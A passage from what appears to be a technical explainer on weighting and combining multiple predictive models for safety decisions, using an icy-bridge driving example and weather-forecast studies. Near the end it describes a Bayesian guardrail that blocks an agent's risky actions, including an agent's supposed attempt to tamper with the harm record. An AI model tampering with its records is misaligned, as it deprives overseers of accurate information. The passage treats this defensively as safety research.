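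A set of models can also give the wrong answer when one of its members has the right one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct for 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was correct for only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Combining different models still helps more than repeating one model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated votes among three programs. Groups from the same language model achieved 27% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and mixed groups achieved 44%. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped even more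 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which is a bad sign for safety because hazards often lie at the edges of normal operation.

### A physics model beside a learned one

Equations of motion may still cover situations missing from a system's own driving or flight records, because they do not come from those records. They have other weaknesses, such as being unable to resolve processes smaller than the simulation grid. In *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026), a learned model predicted sea level well at each of eight tide gauges but predicted the relationships between gauges worse than random draws from past records did. In a simplified atmosphere, learned models had the same fault, even with more training data, and physics-based models did not.

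Weather forecasting provides the best available test of whether an older kind of model is worth keeping for rare cases. Weather models take no actions as input, so they are not full world models, but they include both learned and physical predictors. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre ECMWF. Each model issued a single forecast for every place and time. The table covers land outside Antarctica in 2022, at lead times from one to ten days. Each cell gives the percentage of new records the model missed, followed by the percentage of the records it forecast that did not occur.

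| Model | Heat: missed / false | Cold: missed / false | Wind: missed / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47 / 65 | 49 / 46 | 62 / 62 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 70 / 50 | 70 / 37 | 91 / 68 |
| Aurora (learned) | 73 / 29 | 65 / 22 | 90 / 36 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 82 / 50 | 94 / 43 | 96 / 76 |

HRES missed the fewest records of every type. It missed 47% of heat records, while Aurora missed 73%. The table does not include the share that both models missed, but it must be between 20% and 47%. Adding HRES to Aurora would therefore catch at least another 26% of all heat records. It would also bring many false alarms, since about two in three of HRES's heat-record forecasts were wrong.

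This trade-off explains why studies have disagreed about which kind of model is better. HRES generally scores better than the learned models when the score counts only cases where a record occurred. All three learned models score better than HRES at longer lead times when the score also penalises false alarms and weights them more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically corrected each model's forecasts before scoring them, and found that the learned models could potentially predict records more accurately.

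The case for the physics model is weaker when the learned system issues many possible forecasts instead of one. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the heat records in 2022 exceeded every forecast in a set. For ECMWF's physics-based set, 39–45% of the records did, depending on lead time, compared with 9–17% for the learned WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. Before discarding an older model for missing rare events, it is worth checking whether a simple correction would fix the problem.

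Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, for heat two days ahead, about 99% of the learned system WeatherNext 2's improvement over the physics-based set at the record threshold came from cases where no record occurred. When a record did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecast error was 3% larger than the physics-based set's, and 18% larger in the 28 most extreme cases. Wessel and colleagues instead found that learned systems had smaller errors when heat records occurred. The two studies checked forecasts against different reconstructions of the weather, and Van Velthoven and colleagues show that this choice can reverse a ranking. For record wind two days ahead, a small learned system scored 29% worse than the physics-based set, while the other three learned systems scored 16–19% better.

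Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that record-breaking weather in one place may also resemble weather from other places in a model's training data. These comparisons therefore do not show how well a learned model predicts a danger that is missing from all its training data.

The case for keeping a physics model is strongest when the learned model issues a single averaged forecast. A good learned ensemble may make the physics model unnecessary for record heat. Keeping the physics model is a sensible precaution when the training data contain nothing like the danger, though the weather results do not test this. The two kinds of model are also not fully independent, because learned weather models train on reconstructions that a physics model helped to produce. Wessel and colleagues suggest this may be how the learned models acquired a weaker form of the physics model's difficulty with night-time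 temperatures.

### A conservative abstraction

A conservative abstraction is a simple model that allows every outcome the real system can produce, and usually some that it cannot. Its errors are false alarms instead of misses. If no path in the abstraction leads to harm, no path in the real system does either, as long as the abstraction's assumptions hold. The equation that allowed a car any speed from 1 to 1.5 times its normal speed is one example.

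A very loose abstraction predicts harm almost everywhere. Counterexample-guided refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for checking hardware and software designs, tightens the abstraction only where necessary.

1. The engineer groups many situations together. Here a single group covers speeds up to 20 metres per second and friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.7.
2. A program searches the abstraction for a path to harm. At 20 metres per second on the slipperiest road, the braking equation gives a stopping distance of 204 metres, so the car could hit the barrier. This path is the counterexample. If the search had found none, the process would stop here.
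3. The engineer replays the counterexample in a more detailed model. If the collision happens there too, the hazard is real in that model and the design has to change.
4. If the collision cannot happen, the engineer finds the step that fails. Suppose friction falls below 0.4 only in freezing weather, when a limiter holds the car to 10 metres per second. The abstraction had combined a summer speed with a winter road.
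5. The engineer splits the group at that point and searches again. In warm weather the car may travel at 20 metres per second, but friction is at least 0.4. In freezing weather friction may be 0.1, but the speed is at most 10. The longest stopping distance is now 51 metres in both groups, so the car can always stop in time.

If the limiter had allowed 12 metres per second, the freezing group would have given 73 metres. The replay would have confirmed the collision.

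The third step is risky for a mixed set because it removes warnings that the detailed model doesn't reproduce. Suppose ice can remain on a shaded bridge after the air has warmed above freezing, and the detailed model leaves this out. Refinement would then delete the only warning of ice in the set. An engineer should rule out an outcome because of a physical limit or a measurement, never just because a learned model fails to reproduce it.

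### Admitting a model to the set

The following procedure tests a candidate by what it adds to the models already in the set.

1. **List the hazards without using the models.** Accident reports, engineering analysis and failures of similar systems are good sources. Each kind of hazard needs its own test cases, which must stay out of all training data. If the records contain no examples, as with skids on the icy bridge, the cases have to come from physical trials such as tyre tests on ice.
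2. **Count the joint misses.** The engineer runs the current set and marks every case that all its models miss, separately for each kind of hazard. A count of zero is weak evidence when there are few cases, as with the ten clean crossings of the icy bridge.
3. **Run the candidate on the marked cases.** Suppose two networks jointly miss 20 of 400 hazards. A third network that catches one of the 20 lowers the joint miss rate from 5% to 4.75%, while a friction equation that catches 12 lowers it to 2%.
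4. **Trace what the candidate shares with the others.** This includes training data, simulator code, sensors and assumptions. A friction equation and a neural network that both read the same faulty thermometer can miss the same ice.
5. **Measure the false alarms on ordinary cases.** If the candidate predicts harm everywhere, it will catch every marked case and be of no use. The engineer also checks that it can run in the time available.
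6. **Check whether the candidate can change an action.** A model that catches a hazard only after the last moment for braking does not help the car, though it may help someone investigating the crash.
7. **Admit it for a stated purpose.** The record should name the hazards that justify keeping the model and the conditions in which its predictions hold. The engineer then removes each older model in turn and repeats the count. If the joint misses do not rise for any kind of hazard, that model may be redundant, but one with a distinct physical mechanism should stay when the test cases are too few to settle the matter.

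## Giving the models weights

An engineer who keeps both S and D has two estimates of the chance of a skid during a fast crossing in freezing weather, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20. Giving each model a weight combines the estimates into one forecast. Engineers usually calculate the weights from the record, which works badly for dangers that rarely appear in it. The evidence here comes from sets of statistical models that differ in structure, such as regressions and price forecasts. None of them is a world model inside a planner, but the formulas apply to any model that assigns probabilities to outcomes.

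### Bayesian model averaging

Suppose that one of $K$ models $M_1, \dots, M_K$ is true and nobody knows which. Given the record $y$, the probability of a new outcome $\tilde y$ is then

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\tilde y \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y).$$

The weights are the posterior probabilities of the models, which come from Bayes' rule:

$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k)}{\sum_{l} p(y \mid M_l)\,p(M_l)}, \qquad p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\,p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\,d\theta_k.$$

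The integral averages the fit over every parameter value that the model's prior allows. S and D have no parameters to fit, so $p(y \mid M_k)$ is simply the probability each gives to the record. After the ten clean crossings D has a weight of 0.93%, and the averaged chance of a skid on the next fast, freezing crossing is

$$0.0093 \times 0.05 + 0.9907 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00047,$$

or about 1 in 2,100. Almost all of it comes from D. A skid would then raise D's odds to about 47:1 and the forecast for the next such crossing to 4.9%, provided D is still in the set. Draper cites the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the principle, Cromwell's rule: a possibility with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, whatever happens.

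Averaging is optimal under strict conditions set out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017). One of the models must have generated the data, and the priors for both the models and their parameters must be correct. Under these conditions, no other forecast has a better expected log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened.

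A weaker guarantee holds without those conditions. The averaged forecast gives any record at least $w_k$ times the probability that model $k$ gives it, where $w_k$ is the model's prior weight. As van Erven and colleagues point out, the average's total log score can therefore never fall more than $-\ln w_k$ behind model $k$'s. D's prior weight is 1/65, so the limit is 4.2 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). This loss is small over thousands of crossings, but nearly all of it would come at the first skid, which had about a hundredth of the probability under the average that it had under D.

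### The space shuttle and the price of oil

Draper's 1995 paper contains one case in which the record supplied useful weights and one in which a zero weight did the damage.

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded shortly after take-off in January 1986, when a joint sealed by rubber O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would make the rings fail, because the forecast for the launch was 31°F and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. In 1989 Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published an analysis of the data available that night, using a single model, a logistic regression on temperature. Their estimate of the chance that the primary O-ring in a joint would erode at 31°F had a mean of 0.88 and a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper calculates that observing about three joints at 31°F would have justified this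 much confidence, but nobody had observed any.

He repeated the analysis with six models, which he considered equally probable at the start.

| Model | Weight after 23 flights | Mean chance of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 28.2% | 0.97 |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 28.6% | 0.90 |
| Temperature, probit curve | 30.0% | 0.85 |
| Temperature and leak-test pressure | 6.4% | 0.88 |
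| Temperature and its square | 6.3% | 0.54 |
| No temperature effect | 0.5% | 0.05 |

The first five models give almost the same predictions over the temperatures of past flights and differ noticeably only at colder temperatures. The averaged estimate again has a mean of 0.88, but its 90% interval runs from 0.33 to 1, and its variance is more than twice that of the logistic model alone. About 30% of the variance comes from differences between the models.

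The extra uncertainty did not change the conclusion that the launch was too dangerous. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley had estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more. The record was also enough to discredit the most reassuring model, in which temperature had no effect, because temperature had already affected erosion on milder days. Some people involved in the launch decision had favoured that model. The bridge record contains no such evidence of the danger, since S and D make the same predictions for every crossing except the fast, freezing ones.

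The ten-model oil forecast was based entirely on one of twelve scenarios. It predicted a price of $39, with a band of $27 to $51, but the actual price was $13. Draper redid the forecast with a weight of 32% on the main scenario and 4% or 8% on each of the others, depending on how many unusual conditions had to occur together. He also allowed for error in each forecast. The mean rose to $46, further from the actual price, but the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile widened to $20–92. The actual price was still just below the 1st percentile of $14.

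Differences between scenarios accounted for about 40% of the variance in the new forecast, differences between the models for another 40%, and errors in individual forecasts for the rest. The original band included only the differences between models. Draper argues that governments and companies would have hedged much more if they had seen the wider range, and that everything needed to calculate it was available in 1980. His conclusions stayed much the same when he varied the main scenario's weight between 20% and 49%, so the exact weights mattered far less than giving the other scenarios some weight.

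### Why one model ends up with all the weight

Bayesian averaging behaves differently under misspecification, when no model in the set is true. The log odds between two models A and B are

$$\ln \frac{p(M_A \mid y)}{p(M_B \mid y)} = \ln \frac{p(M_A)}{p(M_B)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p_A(y_i)}{p_B(y_i)}.$$

Let $p^*$ be the real distribution of outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model is from it:

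$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_k) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p_k(y)}\right].$$

With independent observations, the average term in the sum approaches $\Delta = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_B) - \mathrm{KL}(p^* \| p_A)$, so the odds grow roughly as $e^{n\Delta}$. A difference of 0.01 nats per observation gives odds of about 22,000:1 after 1,000 observations. This is the right result if A is true, but even when both models are wrong, the less wrong one ends up with nearly all the weight, and averaging in effect selects a single model.

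The closest model in this sense may also be the more dangerous to rely on. Suppose the real skid rate on fast, freezing crossings is 1 in 200. D overstates it tenfold and S understates it 500-fold, yet the divergence is 0.035 nats for D and 0.026 for S. S is closer because 199 in 200 crossings have no skid, and S predicts those slightly better. With enough data, averaging would therefore put nearly all the weight on S, whose predicted skid rate is close to zero.

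The weight can swing widely before it settles. If the firm had recorded five skids in 1,000 of these crossings, the data would favour S by about 4,600 to 1. With seven skids, they would favour D by about 6,000 to 1. A difference of two skids should not make anyone nearly certain of either model.

Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, points out that the problem extends beyond Bayesian weights to every scheme that scores each model separately and sets its weight in proportion to $e^{-\text{score}}$. Weights based on the Akaike information criterion, a relative of BIC, are one example. In the printed discussion of Draper's paper, David Spiegelhalter suggested matching the set of models to the amount of data, with a few quite distinct models for a small sample and finer gradations for a large one.

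Near-duplicate models can also distort the weights. If an engineer adds nine near-copies of S and gives all eleven models equal priors, D's prior weight drops from 1/2 to 1/11, although nobody has learned anything about ice. This can easily happen when a mixed set includes an ensemble of models with the same architecture. A simple remedy is to give each kind of model a prior weight first and then divide that weight among its copies.

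### Stacking

Stacking scores the combined forecast instead of scoring the models one at a time. Each model predicts every observation $y_i$ from a fit to all the others, written $y_{-i}$. The weights are the ones that would have given the best combined predictions:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

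Fitting every model $n$ times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate the leave-one-out predictions from a single fit of each model. They recommend stacking over Bayesian averaging when the true model is not in the set. Yao (2019) adds in *Bayesian Aggregation* that duplicate models do not harm a stacked forecast.

With five skids in 1,000 fast, freezing crossings, stacking gives D a weight of 10%. The combined forecast is then 1 in 200, which is exactly right, although neither model predicts it. With the ten clean crossings, however, the sum to maximise is

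$$10 \ln\bigl(0.95\,w_D + 0.99999\,(1 - w_D)\bigr),$$

which is largest when $w_D = 0$. Bayesian averaging had at least left D with 0.93%. If the next crossing ended in a skid, stacking would move all the weight to D at once, because one skid in eleven is a higher rate than even D predicts.

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) proves that when models' predictions are clearly separated, a model's stacking weight is roughly the share of cases in which it predicts best, and the weight can be zero only if that share is small. This is reassuring for ordinary forecasting, but a model kept for a rare hazard predicts best in only a small share of cases, and stacking gives it little extra credit for being right by a wide margin. Yao advises against discarding models just because their weights are small.

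In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested stacking on models that nobody would expect to be true, because a language model had written them. They gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B a description of a forecasting problem and had it write 250 statistical programs. They did this for expected yearly losses from wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes in US counties. After removing duplicates and programs that failed to run, they fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others.

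Bayesian averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program in each task. Stacking split the weight mainly between two programs, 67:33 for wildfires, 59:41 for floods and 76:24 for hurricanes, with a third hurricane program getting 0.3%. The hurricane program that averaging favored got essentially no weight under stacking. Even so, the two methods had almost identical log scores on the test counties. For hurricanes, averaging scored −5.98 and stacking −6.00. The near-certainty of the Bayesian weights was therefore unwarranted, but spreading the weight did not measurably improve the forecasts. Ten counties are also too few to test whether either method handles exceptional losses.

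Bhide and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the stacking weights towards the Bayesian ones. This makes the calculation more stable, but does little to protect a model that Bayesian averaging has already given almost no weight.

Vassend's own method combines the two approaches. It starts from each model's optimism $o_k$, the amount by which its fit to the data it was trained on exceeds its fit to new data. This gives starting weights $w_k^{o} \propto e^{-o_k}$, and the final weights minimise

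$$\sum_k w_k \ln\frac{w_k}{w_k^{o}} - \sum_i \ln \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i).$$

The first term penalises departures from the starting weights, and the second rewards the accuracy of the combined forecast, as stacking does. In Vassend's tests the method did as well as stacking or better, especially on small samples. It also never gives a model a weight of exactly zero, because the first term becomes infinitely steep as a weight approaches zero.

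The skid rates in S and D were not estimated from the record, so neither model can overfit it, and both start with equal weights under this method. The table shows the weight each method gives D for four possible records of fast, freezing crossings.

| Record | Bayesian averaging | Stacking | Vassend's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 crossings, no skids | 0.93% | 0% | 38% |
| 11 crossings, 1 skid | 98% | 100% | 71% |
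| 1,000 crossings, 5 skids | 0.0003% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 crossings, 7 skids | 99% | 14% | 14% |

Bayesian averaging with equal priors would give 37%, so most of the difference between 0.93% and 38% comes from the starting weights. Penalising optimism is fairer to D than penalising the length of its description, since D took its skid rate from tyre tests. Stacking and Vassend's method agree and give stable weights when there are 1,000 relevant crossings, but with ten, D's weight depends almost entirely on the choice of method.

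### What a score can detect in the tail

The problem of small samples would remain under a different scoring rule. Statisticians prefer proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score for stating what they believe. According to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) showed in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts by how they treat the most extreme outcomes. Two forecasts can have nearly equal expected scores even when their tails are very different. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that evaluating rare events can take a large sample even with a suitable score.

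In the bridge example, if the ten clean crossings are part of a record of 10,000, the average log scores of S and D differ by only about 0.00005 nats. A slightly better forecast for dry roads could easily outweigh this difference.

One response is to calculate the weights from events close to the danger. Lawler and Shaby (2026), in *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation of multivariate extremes*, estimate the chance that two fire-weather indices reach extreme values together. They combine six families of models and compare two ways of fitting them. The usual way discards every observation below a high threshold. Theirs keeps the balance between the two indices in those observations, but not how large the indices were. It predicted better on average, particularly with small samples, but it was more biased, and its intervals for the strength of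 the link between the indices excluded the true value far too often.

The delivery firm could do something similar with wheel slip, which a car's sensors can measure on every cold crossing. Its engineers would first have to extend S and D to predict slip as well as skids. Ten cold crossings could then provide hundreds of measurements instead of ten clean results, but the weights would be useful only if slips and skids have the same cause.

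### Weights that depend on the situation

A single set of weights treats a model as equally trustworthy everywhere. Hierarchical stacking gives each kind of situation $j$ its own weights,

$$w_{jk} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{jk}}}{\sum_l e^{\alpha_{jl}}}, \qquad \alpha_{jk} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2),$$

with $\alpha_{jK}$ fixed at zero for the last model. The shared mean $\mu_k$ describes how well model $k$ does in general, and $\sigma_k$ controls how far its weight can vary between situations. If $\sigma_k$ is zero for every model, this is ordinary stacking. If $\sigma_k$ is very large, each situation has to rely on its own data. The method estimates $\sigma_k$ from the data, so situations with few observations stay close to the shared mean.

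Yao, Pirš and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh, using five regressions to predict which families would switch to a neighbour's well because of arsenic in their own. One regression fitted poorly at high arsenic levels, and hierarchical stacking gave it less weight there. Hierarchical stacking had the best average score on the test households and also did best on the 10 to 200 households that each method predicted worst. Separate weights without pooling were nearly all close to 0 or 1 and produced the worst-calibrated forecasts. In a second test, with eight models of the 2016 US presidential election, unpooled weights again did worst, including in states with few polls.

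An engineer could treat fast crossings in freezing weather as a separate situation. Moving all the weight for these crossings from S to D would lower the total log score on the ten clean crossings by only 0.5 nats, so the prior would largely determine the result. By default, that prior pulls the weights towards what worked in other situations. This makes sense for neighbouring states in an election, but here it would give a detailed model that is slightly worse on dry roads a low weight on ice for no good reason. The engineer would do better to set a separate prior for the freezing crossings, based on tyre tests or accident reports.

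Another advantage of weights that are specific to each situation is that they do not need to be recalculated if the next winter has three times as many freezing nights. Ordinary stacking weights would be out of date. This advantage disappears for a situation that never occurs in the record.

### Reserving a minimum weight

The most direct protection for D is a weight that the data cannot reduce below a fixed level. Suppose the engineer reserves 1% for it:

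$$p(y) = 0.99\,p_{\text{rest}}(y) + 0.01\,p_D(y).$$

The combined forecast gives every outcome at least 0.99 times the probability that the rest of the set gives it. The reservation can therefore increase log loss by at most $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats per observation. On the bridge, the actual increase is about 0.0005 nats for a clean crossing in fast, freezing conditions, and zero for the others, where the models agree.

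The benefit grows with the number of clean crossings. After 100 in fast, freezing conditions, ordinary averaging would have reduced D's weight to about 0.009%, and one skid would raise it only to 32%. With the reserved 1%, the same skid would raise it to 98%. Until a skid occurred, the forecast chance of one on such a crossing would stay at about 1 in 2,000, so slowing down would be worthwhile whenever a skid is at least 2,000 times as bad as the delay. An engineer can choose the minimum weight by working backwards from how much worse a skid is than the delay.

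Fixed-share updating keeps weights above zero in another way. It comes from research on tracking the best forecaster when the best one changes over time, to which van Erven and colleagues relate their own switching method for the catch-up phenomenon. After each ordinary Bayesian update, the system redistributes a share $\alpha$ of the total weight equally:

$$w_{t+1,k} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{t,k}^{\text{post}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

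With two models and $\alpha = 0.02$, neither weight can fall below 1%. But the system also redistributes weight after crossings that provide no evidence about ice. If a skid had just raised D's weight to 98%, 100 summer crossings would lower it to 56%. The engineer can avoid this by redistributing weight only after crossings on which the models disagreed.

A minimum weight needs to be temporary. If D keeps its 1% long after the 59 clean crossings that would rule out its skid rate, the car slows down for a risk that the evidence contradicts. The engineer could then replace D with a version that keeps the ice rule but has a lower skid rate, such as 1 in 200.

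Reserving weight for each hazard is also better than reserving it for each model. Fifty models with a guaranteed 1% each would take up half the total weight, which could increase log loss by up to 0.69 nats per observation. Copies of the same model would also each get 1%, so one idea would receive several shares.

Nobody can reserve weight in this way for a danger that no model describes. Draper considers setting aside some probability for "other" but concludes that there is no general way to decide how much to set aside or which outcomes should receive it.

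## Making one decision from several predictions

The weights give the car a forecast, but it still needs a rule for choosing a speed from it. With the same two models and weights, the car may cross the freezing bridge fast or slowly, depending on whether its planner follows the more likely model, averages the two models' predictions, or guards against the worse predicted outcome.

The mathematics below applies to any set of models, including sets that mix simple and detailed ones. The experiments use small artificial problems in which the models share one structure and differ only in their parameter values. They test the decision rules but provide no evidence about combining models of differing complexity.

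### Three rules for one crossing

Write $C_k(a)$ for the expected cost of action $a$ according to model $k$, and $w_k$ for that model's weight.

- Using the selected model means minimising $C_{k^*}(a)$, where $k^*$ is the model with the highest weight.
- Averaging means minimising $\sum_k w_k\, C_k(a)$.
- The worst-case rule means minimising $\max_k C_k(a)$ over the models that still count as plausible.

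Suppose crossing slowly removes the risk of a skid but causes a delay, which we count as a loss of 1. D has a weight of 0.93% after the ten clean crossings. The table gives the expected loss from crossing fast on a freezing night.

| Cost of a skid | Fast, under S | Fast, on average | Fast, under D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 500 |

The worst-case rule slows the car whenever the penalty for a skid is more than 20. The thresholds are about 2,100 for averaging and 100,000 for S alone. At a penalty of 1,000, only the worst-case rule slows the car. At 10,000, averaging slows it too, but a car that runs on S alone still crosses fast.

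If the weights are right, averaging gives the lowest expected cost. Over 100 freezing nights with a skid cost of 1,000, slow crossings cost 100 and fast ones cost an expected 47, so the worst-case rule's expected cost is 53 higher. But D's weight is low mostly because of the simplicity prior. With equal priors, one fast crossing costs about 19 on average, compared with 1 for a slow one, so averaging also slows the car. The worst-case rule gives the same answer for both priors, which is a good reason to use it when nobody can defend the weights. Its weakness is that D has full influence while it counts as plausible and none once it stops, so the decision can depend on where the engineer sets the threshold for plausibility.

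### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use posterior weight to decide which world models to consider. They define an idealised learning agent that takes the following steps each time it acts.

1. It ranks its world models by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the total. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$.
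2. For each policy $\pi$, it finds the lowest value that any model in the set predicts. The value $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected future reward under model $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It adopts the policy for which this lowest value is highest, which is called the maximin policy:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu.$$

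4. It either carries out that policy's next action or lets a mentor choose the action.

Even a high $\beta$ can exclude D, the model that the engineers kept for safety. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with $\beta = 0.95$ "95% pessimistic", but on the bridge it would be no more careful than one that had selected S, because S holds 99.07% of the weight and is the only model in the set. D enters only when $\beta$ reaches 0.9907, and clean crossings can remove it again. With $\beta = 0.999$, D would drop out after 54 of them.

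The mentor is a person or an existing policy that the designers trust. Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it needs a mentor to keep learning. The agent keeps a second set of weights over possible descriptions of how the mentor behaves. Before acting, it draws one world model and one mentor description at random according to their weights, and calculates the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world. It also calculates $Y$, the pessimistic value of its own best policy, and draws a random positive number $Z$. It hands over to the mentor if $X > Y + Z$. For example, if $Z$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, $X$ is 0.9 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent hands over with probability 20%. It also hands over whenever $Y$ is zero, meaning that for every policy some model in the set predicts no reward.

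Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time for any $\beta$.

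Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event $E$, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true model $\mu$. The proof uses a copy of $\mu$ that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. The constant $c_E$ is the copy's prior weight divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the data cannot distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays in the set, and any policy that would cause $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses a different action or asks the mentor.

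This result is useful because designers don't have to list the disasters in advance, but it requires a very high $\beta$. If the doomed copy has a prior weight of 1 in 10,000 and the designers want 99% confidence, $1 - \beta$ can be no larger than one in a million. The theorem also applies to unprecedented improvements, so the agent will avoid them just as reliably until the mentor makes them.

It would not help on the bridge, because the danger there is a rare result of a familiar action. An event in the theorem is an action taken after a certain kind of history, such as crossing fast in freezing weather, which the firm's cars have already done ten times. The agent would slow down only if $\beta$ were high enough to keep D in the set.

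The proofs need strong assumptions. The true environment and the mentor's real policy must both be among the candidates with positive prior weight, and the candidates must include the doomed copies. The rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. Updating the weights over so many models is intractable in general, and the performance results don't bound how many steps the agent needs to catch up with its mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

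### Bounding the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea for a narrower purpose, a guardrail that blocks another system's action if the action's chance of harm might exceed a threshold. Suppose several theories are equally credible and one is correct, but nobody can tell which. The highest estimate of harm among them is then at least as high as the correct theory's estimate. When the theories are not equally credible, the guardrail must exclude the least credible ones without excluding the correct one.

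Let $h_k$ be the chance of harm from a proposed action under model $k$, and $w_k$ the model's posterior weight. Their Proposition 3.3 takes as its cautious theory the model $c$ with the largest product $w_k h_k$. If the observations are independent draws from a true model in the set, then from some point onwards

$$h_{\text{true}} \le h_c.$$

The proof is short. With enough data the true model has the highest weight, so

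$$w_{\text{true}}\, h_c \;\ge\; w_c\, h_c \;\ge\; w_{\text{true}}\, h_{\text{true}},$$

and dividing by $w_{\text{true}}$ gives the result.

For a fast crossing of the freezing bridge, the product is about 0.00001 for S and 0.00046 for D. The product is larger for D because D predicts 5,000 times as much harm, so D is the cautious theory and the guardrail uses its 5% chance of a skid. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the crossing, whereas one based on the averaged forecast of 0.047% would allow it. D would remain the cautious theory until the record contained 85 clean crossings. However, the guarantee does not yet apply. S still has the higher weight, so if D is true, the first inequality in the proof can fail. Proposition 3.3 gives no way to calculate how much data is enough for the guarantee to apply.

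Proposition 4.5 removes this uncertainty and also drops the assumption of independent observations, which rarely holds when a system's past actions affect what it sees. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the $n$-th one if

$$w_{(n)} \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_{(m)},$$

that is, if it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true model's prior weight. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest harm estimate in the set is never below the true one at any time.

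To guard against D being true, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a prior of 1/65 for D, $\alpha$ must be below $0.05/65$, or about 0.00077. D's weight of 0.0093 is well above that, so D stays in the set and the bound is 5%. With $\alpha$ just under the limit, D would leave the set after 59 clean crossings. That is a reasonable point to drop D, because it also takes 59 clean crossings to rule out D's skid rate at the usual 95% level. Bengio and colleagues also prove a looser bound that doesn't require a set of models. It equals the largest product $w_k h_k$ divided by the product of $\delta$ and the true model's prior. On the bridge it gives 60% instead of 5%.

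$\alpha$ is hard to choose because it depends on the prior weight of the true model, and nobody knows which model is true. In practice, the engineer has to decide how improbable a theory can be and still be worth guarding against. A theory that takes 20 more bits to state than S has a prior of about one in a million, and would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.00000005. A set that inclusive would contain many other strange theories.

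A low $\alpha$ also helps when data from normal operation cannot distinguish two theories. Suppose ice can also disable the sensor that records skids. One theory predicts real skids, and a rival predicts only recorded ones, so the two fit the data equally well while the sensor works. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both theories until the recording first fails. If the theory of real harm also counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can block an agent's first attempt to tamper.

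### The exploding bandit

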